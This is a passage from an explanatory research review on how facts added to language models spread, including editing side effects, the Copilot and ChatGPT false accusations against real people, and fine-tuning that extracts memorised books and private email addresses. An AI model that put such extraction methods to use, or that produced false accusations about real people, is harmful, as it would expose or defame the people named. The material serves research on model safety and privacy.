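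This failure offers little protection, because a user can ask where the woman works and then where the company is. The model may also take these two steps itself if it writes out its reasoning, since the employer's name is then in the text when it works out the location. In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, all four models did well on two-step questions when they could reason in writing. Dai and colleagues found a smaller benefit, from 0.124 to 0.390 in Qwen-2.5-7B, perhaps because their training included no examples of written reasoning.

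### Larger and newer models

Large models can also fail to combine facts learned in fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a leading commercial model in 2024, and found that it learned the separate facts but answered two-step questions at chance level when it had to reply immediately.

Newer models are much better at combining facts from pretraining without reasoning in writing. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested this with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-step questions, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also correctly answered 34% of the three-step questions.

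The two newer models did best when the prompt included a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the count, Gemini 3 Pro's two-step score was 46%. Greenblatt also warns of a small chance that Gemini was doing hidden reasoning, because its developer offers no way to turn reasoning off. This concern doesn't apply to Opus 4, which still did about three times as well as GPT-4.

The scores of 1B to 8B models are therefore not a lasting limit on what models can infer from stored facts. The improvement may not extend to newly added facts, since GPT-4o, the largest model in these fine-tuning experiments, is older than Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Repeating Balesni and colleagues' experiment on a current model would show whether it can now combine two facts learned separately in fine-tuning.

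## Does the same thing happen by accident?

Wu and colleagues spread the accusations deliberately. It would be an accident if somebody added a fact for an ordinary reason and the model then used it in answers nobody had trained it to give. The false links that Huang and colleagues found, such as the one from France to Java, come close to this, but the researchers had put that pattern into the training data on purpose.

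Two other lines of research did find unintended spread, though only with harmless facts. Chatbots in public use have also falsely accused real people in ways that closely resemble the accusations in the experiment.

### A new word in the wrong places

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models on one strange text at a time and checked whether it changed their answers on other topics. One text, about hurricanes, ends with the claim that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The researchers call this priming.

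Sun and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 texts, 110 for each of twelve keywords. The keywords are colours, places, jobs and foods, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "haggis". The texts range from plain facts to words in random order. In each experiment, the researchers mixed one text into a model's ordinary training data and usually repeated it for 20 to 40 training steps in a row.

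To measure priming, they used prompts *q* that share the keyword's theme but have nothing to do with the text, such as "The color of the sand typically is". The score compares the keyword's probability before and after training:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over } q \text{ of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid q)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid q)}$$

A score of 1 means no change on average. Even a score of 100 could mean a rise from only one in a million to one in ten thousand, which a user would hardly ever notice. Sun and colleagues therefore also let PaLM-2, a Google model, continue the prompts freely, and found that keywords with higher scores did appear more often.

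Of eight measures taken before training, the best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave to the keyword where it appeared in the text. Texts tended to cause priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held among texts with the same keyword, so it doesn't arise only because some words are rarer than others. It also held in the PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama families, and was already visible after a model had seen a text three times, with twenty training steps between repetitions.

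The reason is unclear. A surprising word's probability has to rise more before the model has memorised it, so one might expect priming to grow with memorisation. The two grew together in PaLM-2 during the first five training steps, but not in Llama or Gemma.

Priming carries a learned answer over to a new subject, whereas the accusations keep the subject and change the relation. The model had learned (joy, colour, vermilion) and produced (sand, colour, vermilion), with roughly the same relation. In the sum in Huang and colleagues' model, "vermilion" has gained points in the column for questions about colour, while "Cody Ross" has gained them in the column for Gene Finley. Priming was much weaker, though still present, when the prompts had a different theme, such as countries or jobs.

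The harm would therefore fall on different people. If a model learned a surprising report that one person had committed an unusual crime, priming might lead it to attribute that crime to others. This is an inference, because none of the twelve keywords was an accusation.

### Two ways to reduce priming

If surprise causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues tested this by having Gemini rewrite texts so that a related word prepares the reader for the keyword. For example, one text claims that ripe bananas are vermilion. The new version first describes the banana as bright red-orange, then gives "vermilion" as the more accurate word.

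They applied this to the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming. The median reduction in the priming score was 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma-2b and Llama-7b, and the models still learned the original texts. Some decrease was likely anyway because the researchers chose the texts with the highest scores, but plain rewrites of the texts reduced priming less. However, the score tracks only the keyword, so it would not detect if the model began to describe sand as red-orange instead.

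The second remedy changes the weights rather than the text. After training, Sun and colleagues undid the largest 8% of the weight changes. In PaLM-2, the median priming score fell by 96%, while the model's memory of the text remained largely intact and its predictions of Wikipedia text got no worse. Undoing only 4% of the changes had little effect. They found the method by chance and do not know why it works.

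A 96% reduction is impressive, especially from a method that requires no new data. But Sun and colleagues designed both remedies to stop words from spreading to new subjects. It is unclear whether either would stop a memorised name from spreading to a new relation of the same subject. The second remedy leaves the model's memory of the text in place, so it may not help if the accusations come from a strong association between two names.

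### Editing one fact and damaging others

Model editing offers a closer match, because unwanted changes there often affect other relations of the same subject. The best-known method, ROME, changes the weights of a single layer. Suppose a researcher wants a model to place the Eiffel Tower in New York. ROME first searches for a list of numbers, $v^*$, that makes the model answer "New York" if the layer produces it at the end of the name "Eiffel Tower". It then replaces the layer's weights with new ones, $\hat{W}$, such that

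$$\hat{W} k^* = v^*$$

Here $k^*$ is the layer's input for "Eiffel Tower". ROME also changes the layer's output for other inputs as little as possible.

The equation ties the new numbers to the tower's name rather than to questions about its location. A question about the tower's colour or height contains the same name, so it can retrieve the same numbers.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured how often this causes errors. They edited 1,683 facts, one at a time, and asked each edited model about a different property of the same subject. The model passed if it gave the true answer a higher probability than the object from the edit. In one of their examples of failure, an edited model gives the colour of the Eiffel Tower as New York.

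The table shows the percentage of questions that the models passed. The last column includes a fix that Wang and colleagues propose.

| Model | Before editing | After ROME | After ROME with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 79.7 | 11.9 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 92.7 | 29.4 | 47.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion weights | 83.8 | 15.1 | 34.9 |

With only two answers to compare, random guessing would score 50%. All three edited models scored much lower, so the edits had made them usually give the wrong answer a higher probability than the true one. In GPT-J, the edited object had an average probability of 48.4% on these unrelated questions, and the true answer only 3.3%.

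A model would behave this way if it repeated the associated name whatever the question, as when it generates the claim that Clara Bellmont abused Redwood University. Here the behaviour appears without any training on the second relation.

A common check, asking the model about other subjects, would have missed most of the damage. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-J questions such as where the Louvre is, its score fell only from 82% to about 80%. But when they put the edited sentence about the Eiffel Tower before the question about the Louvre, the score fell from 62% to 30%. The name of the edited subject seems to trigger the error wherever it appears in the prompt.

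Wang and colleagues trace the problem to attention heads that focus too strongly on the edited subject. The more a model's attention had shifted after an edit, the more probable the wrong answer tended to be. Much stronger evidence than this correlation comes from an experiment in which they replaced the edited model's attention in ten consecutive layers with the original model's. This cut the average probability of the wrong answer by 54% on one of the two tests that mention the edited subject and by 90% on the other.

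During editing, their fix penalises any attention head that attends to the subject more strongly than any head in that layer did in the original model. With ROME, it raised the scores by 16 to 20 percentage points, while results on reworded questions about the edited fact fell by only about three points. The best of the three models still failed more than half of the questions about other properties.

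### Why a successful edit spreads too far

*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem and attributes it to where ROME makes its change. A language model processes text from left to right, so in "Lionel Messi plays for the club called", it processes Messi's name before the words about a club. ROME changes what happens at the name, so the change can't depend on a relation that comes later.

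One edit changed Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. After this edit, made with ROME, the model also placed him at the club Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona. This error is more worrying than giving a tower's colour as "New York", because it is plausible. The model named a club that fits the new language instead of repeating "Chinese".

Their alternative, RETS, makes the change later in the network and at the end of the words that express the relation, and adds a constraint to protect facts about other subjects. The table compares RETS with ROME and with fine-tuning that limits how much the weights can change. The first score is for reworded questions about the edited fact. The second is how often the original answer to a question about another relation still ranked above the edited object.

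| Model | Method | Edited fact in new wordings | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | ROME | 96.4 | 41.1 |
| GPT2-XL | RETS | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| GPT2-XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 47.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | RETS | 74.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 47.4 | 89.1 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | ROME | 93.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | RETS | 74.6 | 83.1 |

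Of the three methods, ROME is the best at carrying a new fact over to other wordings and the worst at keeping it out of answers about other relations. Both results probably come from tying the answer firmly to the subject's name. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that a method can score highly on the usual tests by recognising the subject and giving the new object, even if it ignores the relation.

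RETS has drawbacks besides its lower score on new wordings. In GPT2-XL, it scored 68.6 on facts about other subjects, compared with 76.0 for ROME, and the model's writing also scored worse on a measure of fluency.

The two papers disagree about how common the problem is. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-J edited with ROME scores 11.9 on other relations, while Liu and colleagues report 48.5. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. Liu and colleagues used the original model's top predictions as the right answers, so every unedited model scored 100, and an edit may be less likely to displace an answer the model strongly favours. Their score could also be too high. In the Messi example, they compare "FC Barcelona" with "Chinese", so the model could pass even if its actual answer is Shanghai Shenhua.

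Some consequences of an edit should spread to related facts, so stopping all spread would not solve the problem. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses a test in which a model learns that the musician Prince has a different sibling. The model should then change its answer about the sibling's profession but leave unrelated facts about Prince alone. To do both, it has to distinguish between relations, which models edited with ROME often failed to do.

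These experiments are the best evidence that a fact can move to another relation unintentionally, but they are limited as evidence about accusations. ROME forces one fact into a model far more aggressively than ordinary training does, and fine-tuning did much less damage to other relations in the two models where Liu and colleagues' figures allow a fair comparison. The researchers also did not ask about harmful relations. A person's name given in answer to a question about a crime would look plausible, unlike a city given in answer to a question about colour.

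### The court reporter

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, covered criminal trials for many years. In 2024, he typed his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see how it would present his articles. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) reports that the answers described him as a convicted child abuser. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* adds that they also described him as an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and an undertaker who exploited grieving women. The answers included his full address and phone number, and a remark that it was unfortunate that someone with such a past had a family.

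The accusations were false, but Bernklau did have a connection to the crimes. The heise online article *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that the child abuser, the escapee and the swindler were all defendants in cases he had written about. Copilot had changed the triple (Bernklau, reported on, crime) into (Bernklau, committed, crime).

Of the known cases, this one looks most like the accusations against the mothers. A true pair acquired a new and damaging relation, apparently without anyone intending it. Bernklau suspects that Copilot combined his name with the contents of his decades of court reporting. The same thing could happen to other people whose names often appear next to crimes, such as the lawyers and judges heise online mentions.

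This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has traced the error inside the model. Copilot can also search the web. If it found Bernklau's articles and placed them in the prompt, the model may have confused the reporter with the defendant while reading them. In that case, research on memorised facts would not explain the mistake. Researchers could test whether memorisation alone can cause this error by training a model without web access on invented court reports and then asking it about the reporters.

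Microsoft removed the false entries, but The Decoder reports that the removal was only temporary. Prosecutors declined to press charges.

### The father in Trondheim

In August 2024, a Norwegian man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" ChatGPT answered that he was the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder his third son.

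Holmen has never been accused of a crime. But the complaint by noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna that represents him, points out that several details in the story were right. Trondheim is his home town, he has three sons, and the age difference between the two boys in the story is very close to that between two of his sons.

The question did not mention a crime, so ChatGPT introduced the accusation itself. In this respect, the real case is worse than Wu and colleagues' experiment.

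Holmen's case is weaker evidence of relation transfer than Bernklau's because no known fact connected Holmen with a crime. According to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, noyb searched newspaper archives and other sources and found no real event behind the story. The model may have stored true facts about his family and added a murder to them, or it may have invented a typical crime story that happened to match details of his life. Trondheim is an easy guess because it is one of Norway's largest cities, but three sons are harder to guess.

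The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that Holmen had made several other searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and that ChatGPT had produced multiple stories, all of them wrong. noyb acknowledged that these searches could have influenced the answer. If they were in the same conversation, they were also part of the prompt, so some of the true details may have come from there rather than from the weights. The more stories a chatbot invents about a family, the more likely one of them is to contain some correct details.

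noyb could not settle the matter, because it says that OpenAI does not respond to requests for access to the data it holds about people. As with Bernklau, nobody has shown what happened inside the model. The two cases establish that a chatbot can join true details to a terrible and untrue claim about a private person, but they cannot establish that relation transfer was the cause.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a "template-answer". OpenAI later told the BBC that it was reviewing the complaint, and that it had since made the version of ChatGPT involved more accurate by adding web search. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) confirms that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it could look people up. But noyb argues that the false information may remain in the model, and that hiding it from users does not satisfy European data protection law.

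noyb filed the complaint with the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025. Ireland's regulator has since taken the lead, and in November 2026 noyb still listed the case as pending, with no update since June 2025.

noyb is asking the authority to fine OpenAI and to make it delete the answer and fine-tune the model until it gives accurate results about Holmen. The editing experiments suggest that this would need careful testing, because correcting one fact about Holmen could also change what the model says about his work or his family. Asking only whether he is a murderer would not reveal such a change.

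## Can facts from pretraining be redirected, or only newly added ones?

Copilot and ChatGPT made false claims about real people, and any facts these models had stored about them came from pretraining. The families in the harmful-relation experiment, however, were invented, and the model had learned about them only shortly before it learned the accusations. Wu and colleagues still extend their warning to facts from pretraining. When discussing the experiment, they say attackers could redirect such facts. In their ethics statement, they write more firmly that memorised facts, including those from pretraining, "can be repurposed for harmful generations".

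None of their experiments supports the firmer wording, but they did run one test on real facts, and other researchers have used fine-tuning to extract books and email addresses that models had memorised in pretraining.

### Retraining on false versions of real facts

Wu and colleagues took 400 real facts for each of their five relations and replaced the object of each fact with a wrong one, such as Paris for the capital of Germany. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on these 2,000 false facts in their usual two stages, then asked about each fact in ten wordings and checked the answers for both the true and the false object.

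The original model had known only 30% of the true facts, or about 600. After the retraining, it responded to questions about these 600 as follows:

- For 37.2%, it gave both the true and the false answer.
- For 29.1%, it gave only the false answer.
- For 12.2%, it gave only the true answer.
- For 21.4%, it gave neither.

The true answer therefore survived for about half of the known facts, even though the training contradicted it. An accusation doesn't contradict a family tie, so a family tie learned in pretraining should survive training on accusations at least as well. That would fit Wu and colleagues' claim that a harmful and a harmless use of the same fact can coexist.

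It was easy for a result to count as "both", however, because the model had ten chances to name each city and a single output could name two. Wu and colleagues do not say whether the two answers came in the same output or in response to different wordings.

The standard for a known fact also seems generous. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the untrained model's average accuracy on real facts of these five relations was 0.10. If the model had answered 30% of the facts correctly in all ten wordings, its average would have been at least 0.30. Unless the two samples of facts were very different, a "known" fact is probably one that the model got right at least once in ten attempts.

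Many of the 600 facts may therefore have been fragile enough for almost any training to disturb. In the run where the model learned its invented facts best, accuracy on real facts of the same relations fell from 0.10 to 0.05, even though nothing in the training contradicted those facts. Some of the 21.4% may be ordinary damage of this kind.

After training on only false answers, the model gave the false answer for 66.3% of the facts it had known and 55.6% of those it had not. Knowing a fact beforehand evidently did little to stop the model from learning a false answer. The rate may have been higher for known facts because new information is easier to attach to familiar names, or because those facts came mostly from relations with clearer questions, such as capitals. For another 7.1% of the unknown facts, the model gave the true answer, although it had not appeared in this training.

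This test keeps the relation and changes the object, the reverse of what the accusations do. The training data also included the false answers, so the model could learn them without any change spreading from other facts. The results show that old and new answers can coexist in a model, but they are not evidence that a new relation can spread across facts from pretraining.

### New relations on old facts

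Mehri and Schütze come closer to testing that, since their label "crab" could spread from Paris to Munich through a link the model had learned in pretraining. They call a fact "active" if it supports this kind of learning, and "inert" if the model can recall it but not build on it.

The results hardly changed when words from thirteen other categories replaced the animals. An insulting label might therefore spread as easily as "crab". However, every label was presented as a detail from a novel, and a model might treat a claim about the real world differently.

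Here a new relation spreads through pretrained facts, which supports part of Wu and colleagues' warning. But each of their labels covered at least five subjects with the same original answer, whereas a mother's name is the answer for only a few people.

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) studied real facts with unique answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the official identifiers of 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary in biology, and tested it on 400 others. For example, the identifier for "mitochondrion" is GO:0005739.

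Before fine-tuning, the model had already memorised the identifiers for 21 of the 400 test terms. Of the other 379, it gave the right identifier for only about 22 (5.8%) at any point during 20 passes of training. It was more likely to do so for terms it had got right at least once in 50 random attempts before fine-tuning.

The relation stayed the same here too, so any stored identifiers that the model produced were still true facts, reached in a new way. The low figure is a reason not to generalise from Wu and colleagues' invented families. Their model was trained on every pair up to 20 times in identical form, whereas a rare identifier, or the name of a private person's mother, may appear only a few times in pretraining, and later training can't redirect a fact that the model barely stored.

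### Books from pretraining

Famous books are at the other extreme, because a model may have seen the same passages many times. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, as a writing assistant might. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books outside the fine-tuning data and measured how much of the original wording the models reproduced.

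They tested 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. They measured the share of each book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five consecutive words across 100 outputs per passage, excluding phrases already in the summary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.4% of a book by this measure, and never more than 26 words in a row.

After fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the three models reproduced an average of 48.5% of the text of books by other authors. GPT-4o reproduced 91.9% of the children's novel *Coraline*, and the longest reproduced passages exceeded 460 words.

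Most of the reproduced text was in short runs, so a user could not read half of a typical book this way. About 77% of the reproduced words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, which on average made up less than 3% of a book. *Coraline* is an exception, with 68.9% of the book in runs of more than 50 words. Some short matches will occur by chance, but Liu and colleagues found far fewer matches when they compared the outputs with unrelated books.

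It made little difference which author's books were used for fine-tuning. Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave similar results, and so did Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright. Training on simple machine-written stories brought out almost no long runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning has to include text that was already in the pretraining data, and that practice at the task alone is not enough.

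That is plausible, but they compared Woolf and the machine-written stories on only one test book, *The Handmaid's Tale*. The stories also differ from Woolf's novels in style as well as familiarity. Novels people wrote after the models' pretraining would be a better control, because they would be unfamiliar to the models but similar in style. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Expand on Summaries Unearths Pretraining Texts* raises another concern, which is that the prompts asked for a particular author's style, and Liu and colleagues do not report what the models write without that instruction.

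A comparison of three versions of Llama-3.1-405B suggests that training it to follow instructions hid most of the text it had memorised in pretraining, but did not remove it. The version straight from pretraining reproduced up to 92% of a book. Instruction training cut this to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami brought it back up to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

Recitation is a new way to retrieve stored text and involves no false relation. It still resembles Wu and colleagues' second stage, because training on some memorised items made others retrievable that were not in the training data. Here, the items came from pretraining and the models were of commercial size.

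The models also often recited the wrong passage. Of GPT-4o's runs longer than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the one summarised. These misplaced passages tended to resemble the summary in meaning, and one passage of *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts. A model can therefore recall a memorised item in response to a request that only resembles the right one, as one would expect if accusations arise from a loose association between names.

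### Personal records

In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) had already used a similar approach to recover personal information. They fine-tuned models on small sets of genuine records and counted how many other records the models then output. After training on ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo returned nearly 70% of the target email addresses. GPT-2 models returned up to 35.2% of email addresses in one collection, 6.2% of locations in another and 2.1% of social security numbers in a third.

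The differences may partly reflect how well the model stored each kind of record, but a work address is also much easier to guess from a name than a social security number.

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, avoided this problem by excluding addresses that follow six common patterns. They kept 200 Enron addresses and tested whether models could recall them from pretraining. They then trained the models on 1,052 factual questions, rewarding correct answers, and repeated the test. The training data included no email addresses.

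| Model | Addresses recalled when given the name, before | After | Real addresses listed without names, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% | 50 | 83 |

The models did not simply become more willing to answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.78% of requests both before and after the training, although the other two models refused slightly less often afterwards. When DeepSeek-V3.1 listed addresses freely, 82% were genuine at both stages, so it was not just producing more guesses.

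As a further control, Zhang and Mireshghallah asked for the addresses of 100 invented employees, and the models never produced one. This is only weak evidence that the models weren't guessing the real addresses, because the invented ones contained arbitrary two-digit numbers that are almost impossible to guess. Some of the real ones may follow less common but guessable patterns, such as a nickname and a surname. A fairer control would invent addresses in the same formats as the real ones.

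The paper also describes its training data as free of any personal information, but one of its sample questions asks for a person's birthday. Rewarding a model for recalling obscure facts about people may be more like training it to recall addresses than that description suggests.

Li and colleagues used a cleaner control, comparing two matched models, only one of which was trained on the target addresses. Fine-tuning still led to recovery of the addresses when its data included none of the target people. However, the addresses were taught in a separate stage, so this evidence about pretraining is less direct.

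In all of these results, the model recovers true facts, since the relation between each person and address stays the same throughout. Still, Zhang and Mireshghallah's training affected pretrained facts without mentioning them. This undermines one possible reason to dismiss Wu and colleagues' warning, which is that pretrained facts might be too firmly fixed for a short second training to affect. The gain was largest in the largest model, but the three models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to size.

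### Harmless pieces that add up

A model can also reach a conclusion that no single training example contains. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single distance was close to enough to identify the place. Afterwards, the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, and could answer questions about its country and local food.

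They did this for five cities at once, with about 5,000 examples each. To rule out lucky guesses, they compared how often the model gave the right answer for one unknown city with how often it gave that same answer for the others. The model consistently beat this baseline, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. But the ability was unreliable. In a similar test with mathematical functions, GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions.

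This is probably consistent with the finding that models rarely combine two separately learned facts when they have to answer immediately. A two-step question requires two lookups while the model is answering, but the many distances all concern one name, and Treutlein and colleagues think the model works out the city during training. By the time someone asks about City 50337, the model can probably treat it as another name for Paris.

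The facts about French food came from pretraining, and the model applied them to a name that did not appear there. The experiment therefore redirects pretrained facts to a new subject, but not to a new relation, and the resulting claims are true. The danger is that a model might identify the person behind a pseudonym from scattered details that are harmless on their own, and then apply every fact it has memorised about that person to the pseudonym. This is an extrapolation, because Treutlein and colleagues tested places, not people.

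In *Connecting the Dots*, models infer a hidden fact from examples. Later work suggests that the order can be reversed. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they see later. This is also inference from stored facts rather than relation transfer.

Narrow training can also change a model's general behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century bird names. Terry (2026) reports in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* that the model then acted as if it were from that century in other respects.

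Terry's own experiment shows how hard such changes are to predict. He trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states, with about a hundred examples each. He expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Instead, both copies' political answers moved away from the original model's and mostly resembled each other. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, while the original almost always gave 9.

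Terry suggests the models may simply have learned to state opinions, or become less coherent. Some of the models' explanations were nonsense or contradicted the rating.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found more regularity when they measured how often a behaviour occurs inside and outside the area a model was trained on. Across different training settings, and across Qwen and Llama models, the two rates approximately follow a line:

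$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{rate outside}) \approx a + b \, \Phi^{-1}(\text{rate inside})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With the invented values *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, a model that behaves unsafely in 50% of cases inside the training area would do so in about 16% of cases outside it. A model that behaves unsafely in 84% of cases inside would do so in 50% of cases outside.

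Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moves a model along the same line, so it reduces the spread mainly by weakening what the model was meant to learn. Training only the later layers can lower the line's slope. For unsafe behaviour, this reduced the spread while the model still learned the behaviour well in the area it was trained on.

A change of persona or era is related to relation transfer but distinct from it, because it changes the model's general behaviour without giving any stored pair of names a new link. The two effects could still combine. A model that had become more likely to make accusations would probably use names it had already stored with a person.

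### The experiment still missing

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of Wu and colleagues' warning. Researchers could run one by teaching a model a harmful relation using some real facts from pretraining, then asking it about the others.

Researchers could do this without accusing real families by using characters from well-known novels and plays, whose relatives a model also learns about in pretraining. For example, many models have memorised (Hamlet, mother, Gertrude). The harmful relation should be one that does not occur in the stories, perhaps blackmail, so the model cannot answer correctly from the plot.

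The researchers would first ask the model, in several wordings, to name characters' mothers. They would then train it on accusations involving half of the character-mother pairs it knew and ask about the other half. They should also ask about characters whose mothers it could not name before training. If it names the right mother much more often for characters whose mothers it already knew, the names must be coming from pretraining.

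The effect would probably be weaker for a character like Hamlet than for Wu and colleagues' invented people, because the model could name his uncle, friend or lover instead. If the model named Gertrude no more often than Horatio, it would be drawing on a general association with Hamlet rather than on the fact that Gertrude is his mother.

A rougher version of the test would need no new training, because Wu and colleagues already have a model that accuses invented people. They could ask it about famous families. Any increase in accusations that name the right relative would be the first direct sign that a harmful relation can spread to pretrained facts. No increase would be hard to interpret, because a model with 1.5 billion weights may not know enough families for the test to work.

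## What does this mean for training that adds knowledge?

Wu and colleagues spread a harmful relation only across facts that they had added by fine-tuning. Developers add facts for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a model about a company's products or about events after its pretraining ended. They can train the model to memorise the facts with a symbol, fine-tune it on ordinary sentences, edit its weights directly, train it on large sets of machine-written documents, or put the facts in the prompt instead of changing the weights. The choice affects how well the model can use the facts and what it forgets, and may affect how easily somebody could later redirect the added facts.

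### What the symbol saves

Wu and colleagues present their two-stage method mainly as a better way to add knowledge. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns all 500 facts directly as questions and answers. The token counts for the two-stage runs include ten passes of memorisation.

| Method | Wordings | Facts per relation in second stage | Training tokens | Accuracy, new wordings |
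|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 6 passes | 1 | – | 66,000 | 0.55 |
| Two-stage | 1 | 50 | 105,500 | 0.76 |
| Two-stage | 10 | 10 | 123,900 | 0.89 |
| Two-stage | 10 | 50 | 219,500 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary, 1 pass | 10 | – | 239,000 | 0.91 |
| Two-stage | 10 | 100 | 349,000 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary, 2 passes | 10 | – | 478,000 | 0.91 |

With one wording, the two-stage method is clearly better. More training doesn't close the gap, since ordinary fine-tuning scored at most 0.55 in up to ten passes.

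With ten wordings, the two-stage method of Wu and colleagues needed 219,500 tokens to match the 0.91 that ordinary fine-tuning reached with 239,000, which is 8% fewer. Wu and colleagues write that both methods reach about 0.9 and that theirs needs half the tokens, but that comparison uses a two-stage run that scored 0.89.

Even this saving may come from the length of the questions. One pass through the 500 facts took about 20 tokens per fact with the symbol, 22 with the first wording, and an average of 48 across all ten wordings. GPT-4 had written some very long questions, including one about a capital that includes the phrase "the moniker of the cosmopolitan region".

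If all ten wordings had been as short as the first, ordinary fine-tuning would have used about 110,000 tokens. The two-stage run that matched it would have used about 155,000, because memorisation alone takes 100,000. Assuming short wordings teach a model equally well, ordinary fine-tuning would then need fewer tokens for the same result.

The symbol could still be useful to someone who adds facts regularly. Once it has a meaning, the model can answer questions about any facts it later memorises with that symbol, so the second stage would not have to be repeated for each batch. Sharing one symbol across facts could also help an attacker, since one new question may give access to every fact stored with it. However, avoiding symbols would not prevent redirection, because the harmful experiment used an ordinary sentence in the first stage.

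### What happens to older knowledge

Wu and colleagues also gave the model MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The model's score fell from 0.39 to 0.33 during memorisation, then rose to 0.40 after one pass of the second training and 0.41 after two.

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 0.25. Memorisation therefore removed more than 40% of the model's lead over guessing. The recovery suggests that the model had kept most of its knowledge, and that training on names and symbols had made it worse at answering questions. The second training consisted of questions, which may have restored that ability. Wu and colleagues say that the evidence is not yet strong enough to claim a full recovery.

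A more specific test was less reassuring. The researchers asked the model about real facts. Some of these used the same five relations as the invented facts, and the rest used ten other relations, such as a person's native language or a product's manufacturer. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy after training at different learning rates.

| Learning rate, in millionths | New facts | Older facts, same relations | Older facts, other relations |
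|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The model lost a lot of older knowledge, including knowledge unrelated to the training, at every rate high enough for it to learn the new facts. Yet Wu and colleagues conclude that their method preserves unrelated knowledge.

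When the model wrote its answers freely, its accuracy on the ten other relations rose from 0.17 to between 0.22 and 0.31 at four of the five rates, and fell to 0.13 at the highest rate. The training contained none of these facts, so the rise probably means that the model had become better at giving a direct answer. The multiple-choice losses in the table are more informative because multiple choice depends less on how a model phrases its answers.

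The losses in the main experiments may have been even larger, because Wu and colleagues report using a learning rate of 10 millionths for them, above any rate in the table. The good MMLU result does not rule this out, because a broad test can miss the loss of particular facts, such as who manufactured a product.

### Do new facts lead to more invented answers?

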